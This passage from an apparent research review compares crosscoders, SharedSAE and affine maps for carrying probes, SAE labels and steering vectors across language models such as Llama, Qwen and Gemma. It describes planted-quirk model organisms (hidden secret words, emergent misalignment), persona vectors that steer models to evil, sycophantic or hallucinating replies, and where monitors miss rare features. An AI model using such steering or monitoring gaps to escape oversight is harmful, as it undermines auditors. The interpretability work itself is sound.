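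The measures of evenness show why a baseline is necessary. Latents paired at random score 3.65 out of 4 because common latents are common in every model, so a score of 3.88 is only 0.23 above chance. An overlap of 0.19 is much better evidence of sharing, even though the number is low.

Another control tests whether latents with the same number in two models actually correspond. If latent 500 in one model were a mixture of latents 500 and 900 in another, a regression that can mix latents freely should predict the second model's codes better than pairing latents by number. It didn't. The regressions explained 66% to 70% of the variation, while pairing by number, with one scaling factor per latent, explained 69% to 74%.

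Switching off selection is a useful check on supposed differences between models, because it reveals responses that were too weak to be selected. Ognev and colleagues did this for 66 SharedSAE latents that looked exclusive and whose codes showed little or no correlation between models. For 41 of them, other models also responded to the same text.

Testing on a different corpus helps show whether a match comes from the models themselves or from the training text. On Wikipedia, which SharedSAE was not trained on, the median correlation under solo selection fell only from 0.79 to 0.72. Both corpora are fairly formal English, though, so this is a weak test for a tool that has to monitor chats or code.

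The most demanding control is a null crosscoder, trained on data where the correct result is known in advance. One version pairs each activation from one model with the other model's activation on a random, unrelated text. The paired activations have nothing specific in common, so any latent that looks shared is an artifact of the method, unless it fires almost everywhere. Another version trains the crosscoder on two copies of the same model, so any latent that looks exclusive to one copy is an error. Latent decoupling could appear even there under the original penalty, since splitting a latent in two doesn't increase the penalty. These runs would give error rates for counts of "shared" and "exclusive" latents, which normally lack them.

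The main crosscoder of Bhatia and colleagues comes close to the first version, although they built it to study languages. It combines one sentence from each of five languages into a single code, and the sentences are matched only by length, so they are not translations of one another. Its latents clearly contain linguistic information, because changes in them over the decades correlate at 0.72 with independent language statistics, compared with 0.28 for an SAE trained on all the languages together. But because five unrelated sentences have to share one code, finding that a latent has a direction in all five languages is only weak evidence that it marks the same thing in each. Shuffling the probe labels can't settle this, because it doesn't change which sentences are combined.

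Researchers can also build artificial models from known concepts. Ognev and colleagues generated three such models, of different widths, from 512 concepts. A joint dictionary recovered the concepts exactly as well as separate SAEs whose latents could be matched freely afterwards, so using the same latent numbering for all three models did not reduce recovery. Researchers could measure false matches by including some concepts in only one model and counting how many appear as shared in the dictionary.

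## What happens to features that only one model has?

A safety team would want to know about any features that a new model has and the old one lacks. Neither route is good at finding them, because a joint dictionary tends to use its latents for features the models share, and a post-hoc map carries over only what the old tools already describe.

### Why a joint dictionary favours shared latents

A joint dictionary has a limited number of latents, and only a few of them can be active on any token. Training fills this space with whatever lowers the total reconstruction error most. Suppose a latent fires on a share *p* of tokens and each time removes a squared error of $g_A$ from model A and $g_B$ from model B. It lowers the average loss by

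$$p\,(g_A+g_B)$$

For an exclusive latent, one of the two terms is zero. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more latent, and two candidates fire equally often. The first removes an error of 1 from each model, and the second removes 1.5 from model B and nothing from model A. The first lowers the loss by 2*p* and the second by 1.5*p*, so the joint dictionary learns the first. An SAE trained on model B alone would have learned the second. The disadvantage grows with the number of models. In a dictionary for four models, an exclusive feature has to remove four times as much error from its own model as a shared feature removes from each.

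Jiralerspong and Bricken credit Mishra-Sharma and colleagues with identifying this bias, and their own crosscoders show it too. In one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the most one-sided latents had some decoder length in the other model. The 500 latents weighted most towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89 for Llama, and the 500 weighted most towards Qwen averaged 0.83 for Qwen. This crosscoder used BatchTopK, so it avoided the shrinkage that made shared latents look exclusive under the original penalty.

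### Reserving latents for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken divides the dictionary into three parts before training starts. One part is shared, and each model gets a part of its own. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

$$\hat a^A=D^A_S f_S+D^A_A f_A,\qquad \hat a^B=D^B_S f_S+D^B_B f_B$$

Here $f_S$ holds the values of the shared latents, $f_A$ and $f_B$ hold those of the reserved ones, and each *D* contains the matching decoder directions. Model A's reserved latents take only model A's activations as input and help reconstruct only those. Their directions in model B are fixed at zero, so errors in model B's reconstruction can't push them towards representing shared features.

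With real models nobody knows which features are exclusive, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic activations. They used 2,048 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as concepts, and made 51 of them (2.5%) exclusive to each model. Each activation was a sum of a few concepts, some of which tended to occur together. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random affine transformation to model B's concept directions. They trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

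The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably normal for a real model. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though reserving latents shortened the delay.

It also beat an earlier remedy from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which reserves some latents for shared features and lets them fire more often so that the others can specialise. That remedy forces each reserved latent to have the same direction in both models, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version but was a disadvantage here because the transformation had scrambled model B's directions.

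Better recovery usually came with more false positives. Some reserved latents matched a concept that both models had, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because an auditor loses more by missing a dangerous feature than by checking a harmless one. False positives matter more for portability. A shared feature that ends up in one model's reserved part has no direction in the other model, so its label and any tool attached to it can't be transferred.

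### Llama against Qwen

For the real comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million matched positions from the middle layers of the same Llama and Qwen models, half from web text and half from chats. The dedicated crosscoder had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. It and the standard crosscoder both reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.817, so reserving latents did not worsen reconstruction.

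The best-known finding is a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Adding the latent's direction made the model produce propaganda, and subtracting it made the answers more truthful. Narrower Qwen latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to poorer countries. In Llama, a latent for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority. In tests on 30 prompts each, the party-alignment and exceptionalism latents had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other.

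Earlier work on forbidden topics had suggested looking for such political differences. A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, revealed a GPT-OSS latent that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, which nobody had predicted. Strengthening this latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work.

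Not all of these latents appear in every run. Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama and Qwen comparison with smaller reserved parts and with two more random seeds at 5%.

| Subject of the latent | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | found | found | found | 3 of 3 seeds |
| American exceptionalism | – | found | found | 2 of 3 |
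| Chinese lending abroad | – | – | found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong; origins of Covid-19; South China Sea | – | – | – | 1 of 3 each |

The first row depends on a generous reading of the labels, because in the standard crosscoder and in one of the 5% runs, the latent's description covers authoritarian governments in general. In the standard crosscoder, it was also only the 1,898th most one-sided latent, so an auditor who checked the top thousand would have missed it. A single training run is not enough to list the features that one model has and another lacks.

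Jiralerspong and Bricken also state that most of the latents in the reserved parts don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The table shows how the reserved latents from the first 5% run fared at each check.

| Stage | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also interpretable from an automatic description | 5,129 | 4,133 |
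| Flagged by a language model as possibly important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as a political difference with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

The flagging step mainly targeted harmful content, so it would have missed harmless differences. Even so, most of the flagged latents concern violence, hacking, sexual content and other topics that both models handle. Several topics appear in each model's reserved part. For example, Qwen and Llama each have a latent for instructions that get around safety measures, and both models refuse such requests in much the same way.

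Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the two models implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A simpler possible explanation is that the reserved parts are too large. Nobody knows the right size for them, and if there are fewer than 6,553 exclusive features, training will fill the remaining space with something else. The duplicated subjects include jailbreaks and manipulation, which a safety team would want to label once and reuse.

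### What the exclusivity score measures

To check whether a latent is really exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken try to move it to the other model using a post-hoc affine map, which doesn't involve the crosscoder.

1. They fit a map between the two models' activations and pass the latent's decoder direction through it.
2. They steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the mapped one, at ten strengths, on three open prompts such as "Tell me something".
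3. A language model rates how similar the two effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means that nothing carried over.

These results exclude latents with no clear effect in their own model. The dedicated crosscoder's reserved latents received a score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's 500 most one-sided latents for each model, many of which scored 1. Shared latents scored almost the same in the two designs. If anything, the comparison favored the standard crosscoder, because its latents were its most one-sided, while the dedicated crosscoder's were a random sample from its reserved parts.

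The score is a much weaker measure of what one model has and the other lacks. A score of 5 means that one particular map failed to reproduce the effect. One latent with the top score made Llama talk about floating islands, while the mapped direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Other latents with top scores concern hiking trails, winter storms, leap years and the web framework Django. An 8-billion-parameter model very likely has some representation of winter storms.

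The language vectors that Chen and colleagues moved between two Gemma models show how such an error can arise. Once mapped, the 9B model's Czech vector rarely made the 2B model answer in Czech, so the exclusivity score would probably class it as exclusive to the 9B model. But the 2B model's own Czech vector often worked, so the map had missed the right direction.

The published formula for the score may add a further error. It maps a direction $d$ as $Wd+b$, which includes the map's offset $b$. For a steering vector the offset should cancel, and Chen and colleagues leave it out. If the code follows the formula, every transferred direction contains the same unrelated vector, which would make transfers fail more often and raise the scores. In three of the five worked examples, Qwen drifted into repeating phrases about "the user", although the three latents were unrelated. A shared added vector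 would fit this pattern, but Qwen might also break down this way under any strong steering.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that calling a latent exclusive is a claim about representation. They note that Llama may contain information about party propaganda without having a direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's. The test doesn't quite establish that Llama lacks such a direction, because a better map, or one fitted on more political text, might find one.

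### Small changes from fine-tuning

The dedicated crosscoder is designed for models that differ a lot. In preliminary runs on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that it could struggle to isolate the features that had changed. The problem is worst after narrow fine-tuning, where training on one small subject shifts the activations slightly but can change behaviour a great deal. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this case by adding a loss for the difference between the two models:

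$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\lVert (a^{ft}-a^{base})-(W^{ft}_{dec}-W^{base}_{dec})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2$$

Here $a^{base}$ and $a^{ft}$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, and $z_\Delta$ holds the values of the latents that aren't shared. The shared latents, 20% of the dictionary, can't contribute to this term.

The extra term helps because the shift between models makes up a much larger share of it than of the ordinary loss. Suppose each activation has a squared length of 100 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.2. A crosscoder that ignores the shift can reconstruct both activations as their midpoint, missing each by 0.1. The ordinary loss is then 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 out of a possible 200, so learning the shift would barely reduce it. In the difference loss, ignoring the shift gives an error of 0.2² = 0.04 out of a possible 0.04.

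Kassem and colleagues also choose text that brings out the difference between the models. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and then run both models over all the resulting texts. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain whatever it learned, even if nobody knows what that is.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk. Some had learned false facts and some hid a secret word. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a preference from lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers steered with the three non-shared latents that had the most extreme relative decoder norms. They report that this recovered latents that cause the trained behaviour in all the settings, and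 that earlier crosscoders found none with a comparable effect. In a misaligned model, one such latent fired on sexualised role-play and manipulative language. In the model trained on numbers, one fired on cats together with numbers.

These results are encouraging, with two reservations. Each model had a planted change that the researchers knew about, which made the right latent much easier to recognise than it would be after an ordinary update. The method also only matched an existing technique that reads activation differences directly, without a dictionary, although that technique relies on an automated agent for probing.

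A more basic limit on portability is that subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense only if both models use the same axes, as a base model and its fine-tuned version roughly do. The difference between Llama's and Qwen's activations would be meaningless. Mapping Llama's activations into Qwen's space first would add the map's errors to the difference, and those errors are probably much larger than the shift the method is meant to find.

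### What a map leaves behind

A mapped probe still detects only the concept it was trained on, so it can't reveal anything new in the new model. An SAE might seem more promising, because it describes the whole activation. But a moved SAE reads the new model's activation $h_B$ only after the reverse map has turned it into $Rh_B+r$. If the old model is narrower, there are directions *v* in the new model for which $Rv=0$. Then

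$$R(h_B+v)+r=Rh_B+r$$

so adding *v* to the activation changes no latent at all. The decoder has the same limit, since everything it writes passes through the forward map and lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than the old model has.

Gemma-3-1B has a width of 1,152, and Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048. An SAE moved from Gemma to Qwen would miss at least 896 dimensions and could not detect a feature that lay only in them. Moving an SAE from the wider model to the narrower one avoids this problem.

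Chen and colleagues offer the rank limit as a partial explanation of why their moved SAEs did badly. Unexplained variance doubled from 0.21 to 0.42 between the 2B and 9B Gemma models. Judging by their figures, the limit seems to explain only a minor part of the average loss. Mapping activations from the larger model to the smaller one and back sends them through the same bottleneck without any SAE. For GPT-2, this round trip raised cross-entropy by 0.04, compared with 0.96 for the moved SAE. For Gemma, the round trip accounted for about a third of the rise.

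But averages reveal little about rare new features, where this limit could do real harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific concepts, while the way they process sentence structure stays much the same. If so, a moved SAE would be weakest on the kind of feature that safety tools are meant to detect. The evidence they give is indirect, because they measured how well the small model's latents carried over, and a test of those latents can't reveal a concept that only the large model has.

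Rank does not limit a map between two models of equal width, but the moved SAE still has no latent for a concept that the old model lacked. It either leaves the new feature in its reconstruction error or represents it with old latents. For example, if the new model has a feature for harmful requests hidden in computer code, the moved SAE might activate only a "computer code" latent, and that label would look reasonable.

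A team could search the reconstruction error for new features, for example by training a second SAE on it. That error would also contain everything the map and the first SAE got wrong, so the results would need the same checking as a crosscoder's reserved latents. The team could also train the moved SAE further on the new model, which would let its latents leave the old subspace. However, Chen and colleagues noticed that latents that never fired in the old SAE, which would have been the obvious place for new features, tended to stay inactive in the new one.

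### Counting exclusive latents

SharedSAE has no reserved parts, so Ognev and colleagues classify its latents by use and call a latent specific if only one model selects it often enough. This class is very unstable because small samples produce false differences. Only 22% of the latents that were specific on 20,000 tokens were still specific on 100,000, while 92% of the latents that all four models used stayed in their class.

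Chance can make a shared latent look exclusive to one model. Suppose all four models use a latent on exactly 0.1% of tokens, the threshold, so each has about an even chance of passing on a small sample. If those chances were independent, exactly one model would pass in 4 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, so the latent would look exclusive a quarter of the time. The real error is probably smaller, because the models are run on the same text and tend to pass or fail together.

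The larger sample is also inconclusive. It produced 1,144 specific latents, but their values had a median correlation of 0.84 between models, close to the 0.91 for latents that all four models used. So the other models often respond to the same text but select the latent too rarely to pass the threshold. The correlation excludes any latent that is inactive in the other models, so it can't rule out a few that are exclusive to one model.

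A bigger difficulty for safety work is that the method does not classify 19,190 of the 32,768 latents, because they fell below the threshold in every model. A latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour would probably be among them. To find out whether a second model shares that latent, a team would need text chosen to bring out the behaviour, because ordinary web text would contain too few examples.

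## Which route gives the closer correspondence when both are tested on the same models?

The two routes can be compared directly on features that two models share. The most direct evidence comes from Ognev and colleagues, who compared SharedSAE with latent matching and affine maps on the same four base models. They designed one of these methods and ran all of them, so it is worth checking what information each method had.

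### Joint latents against matched SAEs

The first comparison is between SharedSAE and four separate SAEs, one per model, with the same dictionary size and training data. Ognev and colleagues paired the separate SAEs' latents by best correlation and measured how well the pairs agreed. In SharedSAE, latents with the same number are already paired. The figures in the table are medians over latents, with each model selecting its latents independently of the others.

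| Method | Correlation of values | Overlap of top 50 positions | Overlap, 13,065 most-used latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.785 | 31.5 | 33 |
| Matched SAEs | 0.428 | 13.5 | 13 |
| USAE | 0.000 | 28 | 28 |
| SPARC | 0.000 | 0 | 19 |

SharedSAE's correlation is 1.8 times that of the matched SAEs, and 86% of its latents correlate above 0.5, compared with 35% of the matched ones. Differences in how often the latents fire don't explain the gap. When Ognev and colleagues split the latents into ten groups by firing frequency, the SharedSAE group with the least overlap still had more than the matched SAE group with the most.

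The other two rows show that joint training doesn't guarantee a close correspondence. USAE and SPARC have lower median correlations than the matched SAEs because many of their latents are rarely used. Among the most-used latents, though, all three joint dictionaries do better than the matched SAEs.

Matching by best correlation is a generous control for one-to-one pairing, because several latents can claim the same partner. Suppose two latents of one SAE, A1 and A2, have these correlations with two latents of another:

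| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both choose B1, which gives an average of 0.75. If each partner could be used only once, the best possible average would be 0.50. A one-to-one pairing can't give a latent a better partner than its best one, so 0.428 is an upper limit for all such pairings. Methods that combine latents could exceed this limit, because they could recover a concept that one SAE splits in two.

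Much of the matched SAEs' shortfall comes from SAE training itself, since even two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model matched at only 0.77. SharedSAE's loss also rewards agreement, so the comparison is a fair guide to which method pairs latents better, but weaker evidence about how similar the models are.

It is also weak evidence about affine maps. A mapped probe doesn't use latents, and an SAE moved by a map keeps its own, so neither requires matching latents between dictionaries. When Ognev and colleagues used a ridge map to feed Gemma's activations into a joint dictionary trained without Gemma, the latent values correlated at 0.722 with those of the other models, much closer to SharedSAE's 0.785 than to the matched SAEs' 0.428.

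Matched SAEs also do better at detection than their correlations suggest. Ognev and colleagues labelled text positions with ten categories of content, took the five latents in each model that best picked out each category, and tested the corresponding latents in the other models. They measured average precision, which is high when a latent's strongest activations fall mostly on the right category. Overall, SharedSAE's latents kept 100% of their original average precision and the matched latents kept 97%. The matched latents were less consistent, though, keeping only 78% to 85% in three categories. These were weak detectors even in their own models, with an average precision of 0.15 to 0.43, so the test doesn't show how well a good safety monitor would transfer.

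SharedSAE's correspondence is weakest for rare latents. Latents that correlate above 0.5 account for 96% of all selections, but 925 latents have correlations near zero. The models select these 925 a median of 76 times in 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 for the latents above 0.5. A latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour could be among these 925.

### Joint codes against affine maps

The second comparison tests how well each route predicts one model's activations from another's. SharedSAE encodes an activation from the source model and decodes it with the target model's decoder. For the other route, Ognev and colleagues fitted a ridge map between the raw activations, using 1.7 million positions and a tuned penalty. Each output coordinate has at most 2,048 weights, so the fit had more than 800 positions per weight, and a shortage of data is unlikely to have limited the map's accuracy.

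Over the twelve ordered pairs of models, the maps had a mean FVE of 0.610, and SharedSAE had 0.726 after eight passes through its training data. SharedSAE scored higher on every pair, by between 0.085 and 0.179, and the gap was largest where the two models were least linearly related. Further training raised its score to 0.749.

This is surprising because regression directly minimises the squared error on which FVE is based. The map also passes on the whole activation, while SharedSAE passes on only 128 latent values. One possible explanation is that an affine map applies the same matrix to every token, whereas SharedSAE can adapt to the text by selecting different latents for different tokens.

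But SharedSAE also used information about the target activation that the map was not given, because the ratio that rescales the source model's code depends on that activation. Suppose a method always predicts the right direction, but the target's length is 10 on half the tokens and 20 on the other half, and nothing in the source shows which. If the method is given the true length, it makes no error. Otherwise, its best constant guess is 15, which is off by 5 on every token.

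A deployed tool would have to replace the ratio with a learned constant. In the smaller preliminary set-up, this change lowered the mean cross-reconstruction FVE from 0.602 to 0.545. If the later score of 0.726 fell by the same amount, SharedSAE's average lead over the maps would shrink from 0.116 to about 0.06. Ognev and colleagues report that the loss is concentrated on Gemma, so SharedSAE might lose its lead on some pairs.

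The target model probably helped in another way too, because the main cross-reconstruction scores use joint selection, in which the target affects which latents are active. Selection using one model alone picks only 73% to 76% of the latents that joint selection picks, so about a quarter of the latents in use depend on the other models. The source model made almost no difference to the scores for individual pairs. Codes decoded into Qwen3 scored between 0.739 and 0.746, and codes decoded into Gemma scored between 0.780 and 0.786. We would expect this pattern if joint selection supplied much of the information, but also if the dictionary captured the same features equally well in every model.

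A stricter test removed both kinds of help. The source model alone selected the latents, and a fixed scale for each pair replaced the ratio. Ognev and colleagues then put the decoded activations into the running target model. These recovered 92% to 96% of the target's cross-entropy, compared with 95% to 97% for the target's own codes. Individual predictions suffered more, with KL divergence roughly doubling from 0.27–0.32 to 0.45–0.65.

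So SharedSAE can carry information between models without access to the target. It is less certain that it does this better than an affine map, because the published comparison with the maps uses only FVE. A method can recover most of the cross-entropy with a mediocre FVE, as the ordinary crosscoder did for Qwen3 when it recovered 94% with an FVE of 0.68. A ridge map might therefore also do well on the stricter cross-entropy test.

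The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared kinds of map between language models each trained on a single language. On all 36 language pairs, the affine map had a lower squared error than the Procrustes map, but the Procrustes map was better at finding the matching text. A small neural network did about as well as the affine map, so making a post-hoc map non-linear may not close the gap with SharedSAE.

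### Carrying labels between models

A close match between latent values is useful mainly because it lets a team reuse labels. Ognev and colleagues tested this with FADE, a framework that scores a written description on four properties:

- **Clarity:** the description is specific and unambiguous.
- **Responsiveness:** the latent activates on text that fits the description.
- **Purity:** the description distinguishes what activates the latent from unrelated text.
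- **Faithfulness:** changing the latent changes the model's behaviour in the way described.

The latents were labelled in two ways. The first method produced one label for each latent from the examples on which the four models' combined score was highest. The second produced a separate label from each model's own strongest examples and kept whichever was clearest on the model it came from. Labels that reached a clarity of 0.9 on at least one model passed and were then scored on all four.

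| Label and where it was scored | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined label, only on models where it was clear | 0.979 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.281 | 10.6% of label–model pairs |
| Combined label, all models | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 17.2% of latents |
| Clearest of four labels, all models | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.422 | 0.205 | 30.0% of latents |

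The labels that passed carried over fairly well. Clarity fell from 0.979 to 0.850 for the combined labels, and part of that drop is inevitable because the first row includes only models where the label had already scored at least 0.9. But 70% to 83% of latents had no clear label to transfer. The share that passed is higher in the last row partly because each latent had four attempts instead of one.

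Since 17.2% of latents have a combined label that is clear in at least one of the four models, and 10.6% of all label–model pairs are clear, such a label is clear in roughly two and a half models on average. A team would therefore need to recheck each label on the new model, although rechecking a label is easier than writing a new one.

Ognev and colleagues chose only 100 latents, so the transfer scores come from at most 17 latents for the combined labels and 30 for the clearest ones. They found no significant difference in faithfulness between SharedSAE's labels and those of the separate SAEs. But the separate SAEs scored higher for all four models, at 0.32 to 0.41 compared with 0.281, and a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

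Labels for abstract concepts are harder to find. Ognev and colleagues searched for latents from 13 families of concepts that earlier interpretability work had reported, using eight matched pairs of texts for each. A latent had to respond in the right direction in all four models, and the new text that activated it most strongly had to fit the concept. Most candidates failed, and six latents passed both tests. One of the six came up in the searches for both moral wrongdoing and distress, but it responds to negative language in general, including words such as "terrible" and "harsh". It matches well across the models but is too broad to use as a detector of wrongdoing.

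None of these label results favours one route over the other. The FADE tests scored the separate SAEs' labels only on the models they came from. A fair comparison would also transfer those labels to matched latents and to SAEs moved by an affine map, then score all the labels on the same target models.

### Persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

A joint dictionary can also transfer a steering vector that was found without it. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with persona vectors, which are directions that make a model behave as a certain kind of character. They found three in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour, using the method of *Persona Vectors* by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025). They then rebuilt each one in Qwen3-8B through a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder:

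1. Compare the persona vector $v^A$ with the Llama direction $d^A_i$ of every shared latent, and keep the ten latents with the highest cosine similarity.
2. Average the Qwen directions $d^B_i$ of those ten latents, using the similarities as weights:

$$v^B=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d^B_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(d^A_i,v^A)$$

3. Scale the result to the length of the original vector and add it to Qwen's activations.

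If two latents have similarities of 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the first contributes two-thirds of the average and the second one-third.

All three vectors had a recognisable effect in Qwen.

| Persona | Highest similarity to one latent | Effect in Llama | Effect in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.35 | dark, nihilistic replies | manipulative, predatory replies |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | invented Nobel Prize winners | invented Nobel Prize winners |
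| Sycophantic | 0.38 | flattery and excessive agreement | flattery and excessive agreement |

The low similarities mean that no single latent represented a persona, so each vector had to be built from several partial matches. The latents closest to the evil persona look relevant, with descriptions that mention torture, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures. For the hallucinating persona, most of the closest latents describe formal writing, corporate language or list layout. These might produce text that looks authoritative, but it isn't obvious why they would make a model invent facts. Rebuilding the vector in Llama from the same ten latents, to see whether it still works, would be a useful check.

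Jiralerspong and Bricken present the results as sample replies, without scores, so it is hard to judge how much of each effect survived. They had also fitted an affine map between the same two models for their exclusivity scores, but they report the persona test only for the crosscoder. Sadeghi and Becker measured affine maps on a similar pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and found that steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment kept 54% to 93% of the native effect. But they tested different concepts and a different Qwen model, so we can't use these results to rank the two routes.

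The two procedures are also similar. If the formula used all the shared latents instead of the closest ten, it would multiply the persona vector by a fixed matrix, apart from the final scaling. That would make it a linear map like those of the other route, except that the matrix would come from the crosscoder's decoder directions instead of a regression. A direct test would transfer the same persona vectors with both matrices and compare the results with persona vectors found in Qwen itself.

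### What the comparisons leave out

Probes are the simplest of these tools, but each study of them tested only one route. Sadeghi and Becker moved their probes with affine maps. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* also used affine maps. It repeated its Pythia test on GPT-2 models and again found that probes for code and language transferred badly until they were retrained. Zhu and Luo compared GB-SAE only with other joint dictionaries, and only on image models.

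A direct comparison wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could train one probe on the old model's activations and use a map to transfer it to the new model. They could train another on the old model's joint latents and apply it unchanged to the new model's values for the same latents. They would then test both probes, along with a native probe, on the same labelled texts.

The comparisons with matched SAEs and affine maps were also limited to small models, using four with one to two billion parameters. Jiralerspong and Bricken showed that a joint dictionary can be trained on models of about eight billion, but not that it aligns them better than a map would. Larger models might be easier to align if their representations converge, or harder if they have more specialised features.

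The choice of layer may also matter. In SharedSAE's preliminary set-up, the mean cross-reconstruction FVE was 0.652 at about half depth and 0.602 near the end of the models. This difference is almost as large as the loss from using a learned constant. The published comparison with ridge maps covers only the later layer.

Ognev and colleagues trained and tested on English text, so their results don't show which route would work better in other languages. They also used base models, whereas a safety monitor usually has to read a chat model. A group that designed neither method needs to repeat the comparison, giving the joint dictionary and the map the same information about the target.

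## What does each route cost, and what does adding the next model cost?

For both routes, a team has to run the models on the same text and save the matched activations, train the dictionary or the map, label the latents, and check that the tools still work on the new model. Published cost figures usually cover only the training, which isn't always the largest part.

### Collecting matched activations

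The amount of matched text differs enormously between studies.

| Study | What it trained | Matched text |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Affine maps | 12,800 short texts, one activation from each |
| Kim and colleagues | A common space for four models | 1.4 million positions |
| Ognev and colleagues | SharedSAE for four models | 3.9 million positions |
| Chen and colleagues | Affine maps | up to 92 million tokens |
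| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for two models | 100 million positions |

As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the run can stop at the layer the tool reads. Collecting activations from two models of 8 billion parameters, each read halfway through, therefore takes about 16 billion operations per matched position. Training takes about six operations per trained parameter for each example. A forward and a reverse map between two such models have 34 million parameters together, so training them takes about 0.2 billion operations per position, or one-eightieth of the compute used to collect the activations. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has about 2 billion parameters, so training it takes about 12 billion operations per position, which is similar to the compute used to collect the activations.

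Saving the activations and reusing them means that training takes a larger share of the compute. Ognev and colleagues made up to 64 passes over the same saved positions, so they had to run each language model only once. Their four models produce 7,296 numbers per position, so storing 4 million positions at 4 bytes per number takes about 117 gigabytes. The 100 million pairs for the crosscoder would take about 1.6 terabytes at 2 bytes per number.

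### Counting maps and parameters

An affine map between two models of width 4,096 has 4,096 × 4,096 weights and 4,096 offsets, or about 16.8 million parameters. An SAE for one of these models with 32,768 latents has 2 × 4,096 × 32,768 weights, or about 268 million. That is about 16 times as many as one map has, and 8 times as many as the two maps needed to move an SAE.

The number of maps depends on how the team connects the models. For six models, mapping each one directly to every other takes 6 × 5 = 30 maps. If one model serves as a hub, each of the other five needs a map to it and a map back, for a total of 10. If the models connect through a shared space, each needs one encoder and one decoder, for a total of 12.

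| Arrangement, all widths 4,096 | For six models | Parameters | Added by a seventh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map for every ordered pair | 30 maps | 503 million | 12 maps, 201 million |
| Maps to and from one hub | 10 maps | 168 million | 2 maps, 34 million |
| A shared dense space of width 4,096 | 6 encoder–decoder pairs | 201 million | 1 pair, 34 million |
| A joint dictionary of 32,768 latents | 6 encoder–decoder pairs | 1.6 billion | 1 pair, 268 million |

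Adding a model takes the same effort with a hub as with a shared dense space. But with a hub, a tool moving between two other models passes through two maps and picks up the errors of both. It also loses whatever the hub model can't represent.

Teams usually need fewer than the full 30 direct maps. They need all 30 only if each model has tools that all the others lack. A developer replacing one model with its successor needs at most two.

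### What joint training costs

A joint dictionary reduces the number of latents to label, but not the number of parameters to train. Four separate SAEs with 32,768 latents each have 131,072 in total, while the joint dictionary has 32,768. SharedSAE has 478.4 million parameters, as many as four separate SAEs would have.

Ognev and colleagues report that the converged dictionary took about four hours to train on one GPU. But they also report 62 passes through the data at about 11 minutes each, which would take more than 11 hours. A restart cut the first 40 passes from the log, so the published time probably covers only the remaining 22, which come to almost exactly four hours. Even 11 hours on one GPU is little compute. All the experiments behind SharedSAE, including the baselines and failed attempts, took about 260 GPU-hours. But the models have only one to two billion parameters, and larger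 models need a larger dictionary and more compute to run.

### Starting a new SAE from a mapped one

An SAE moved by an affine map reconstructs the new model's activations poorly, but it can still be a good starting point for training. Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M and trained it further. The moved SAE needed 30% to 50% fewer operations than an SAE with random starting weights to explain around 90% of the variance. This comparison includes the operations used to fit the map.

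| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training an SAE for Pythia 70M | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Training an SAE for Pythia 160M, full run | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fitting the maps between them | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

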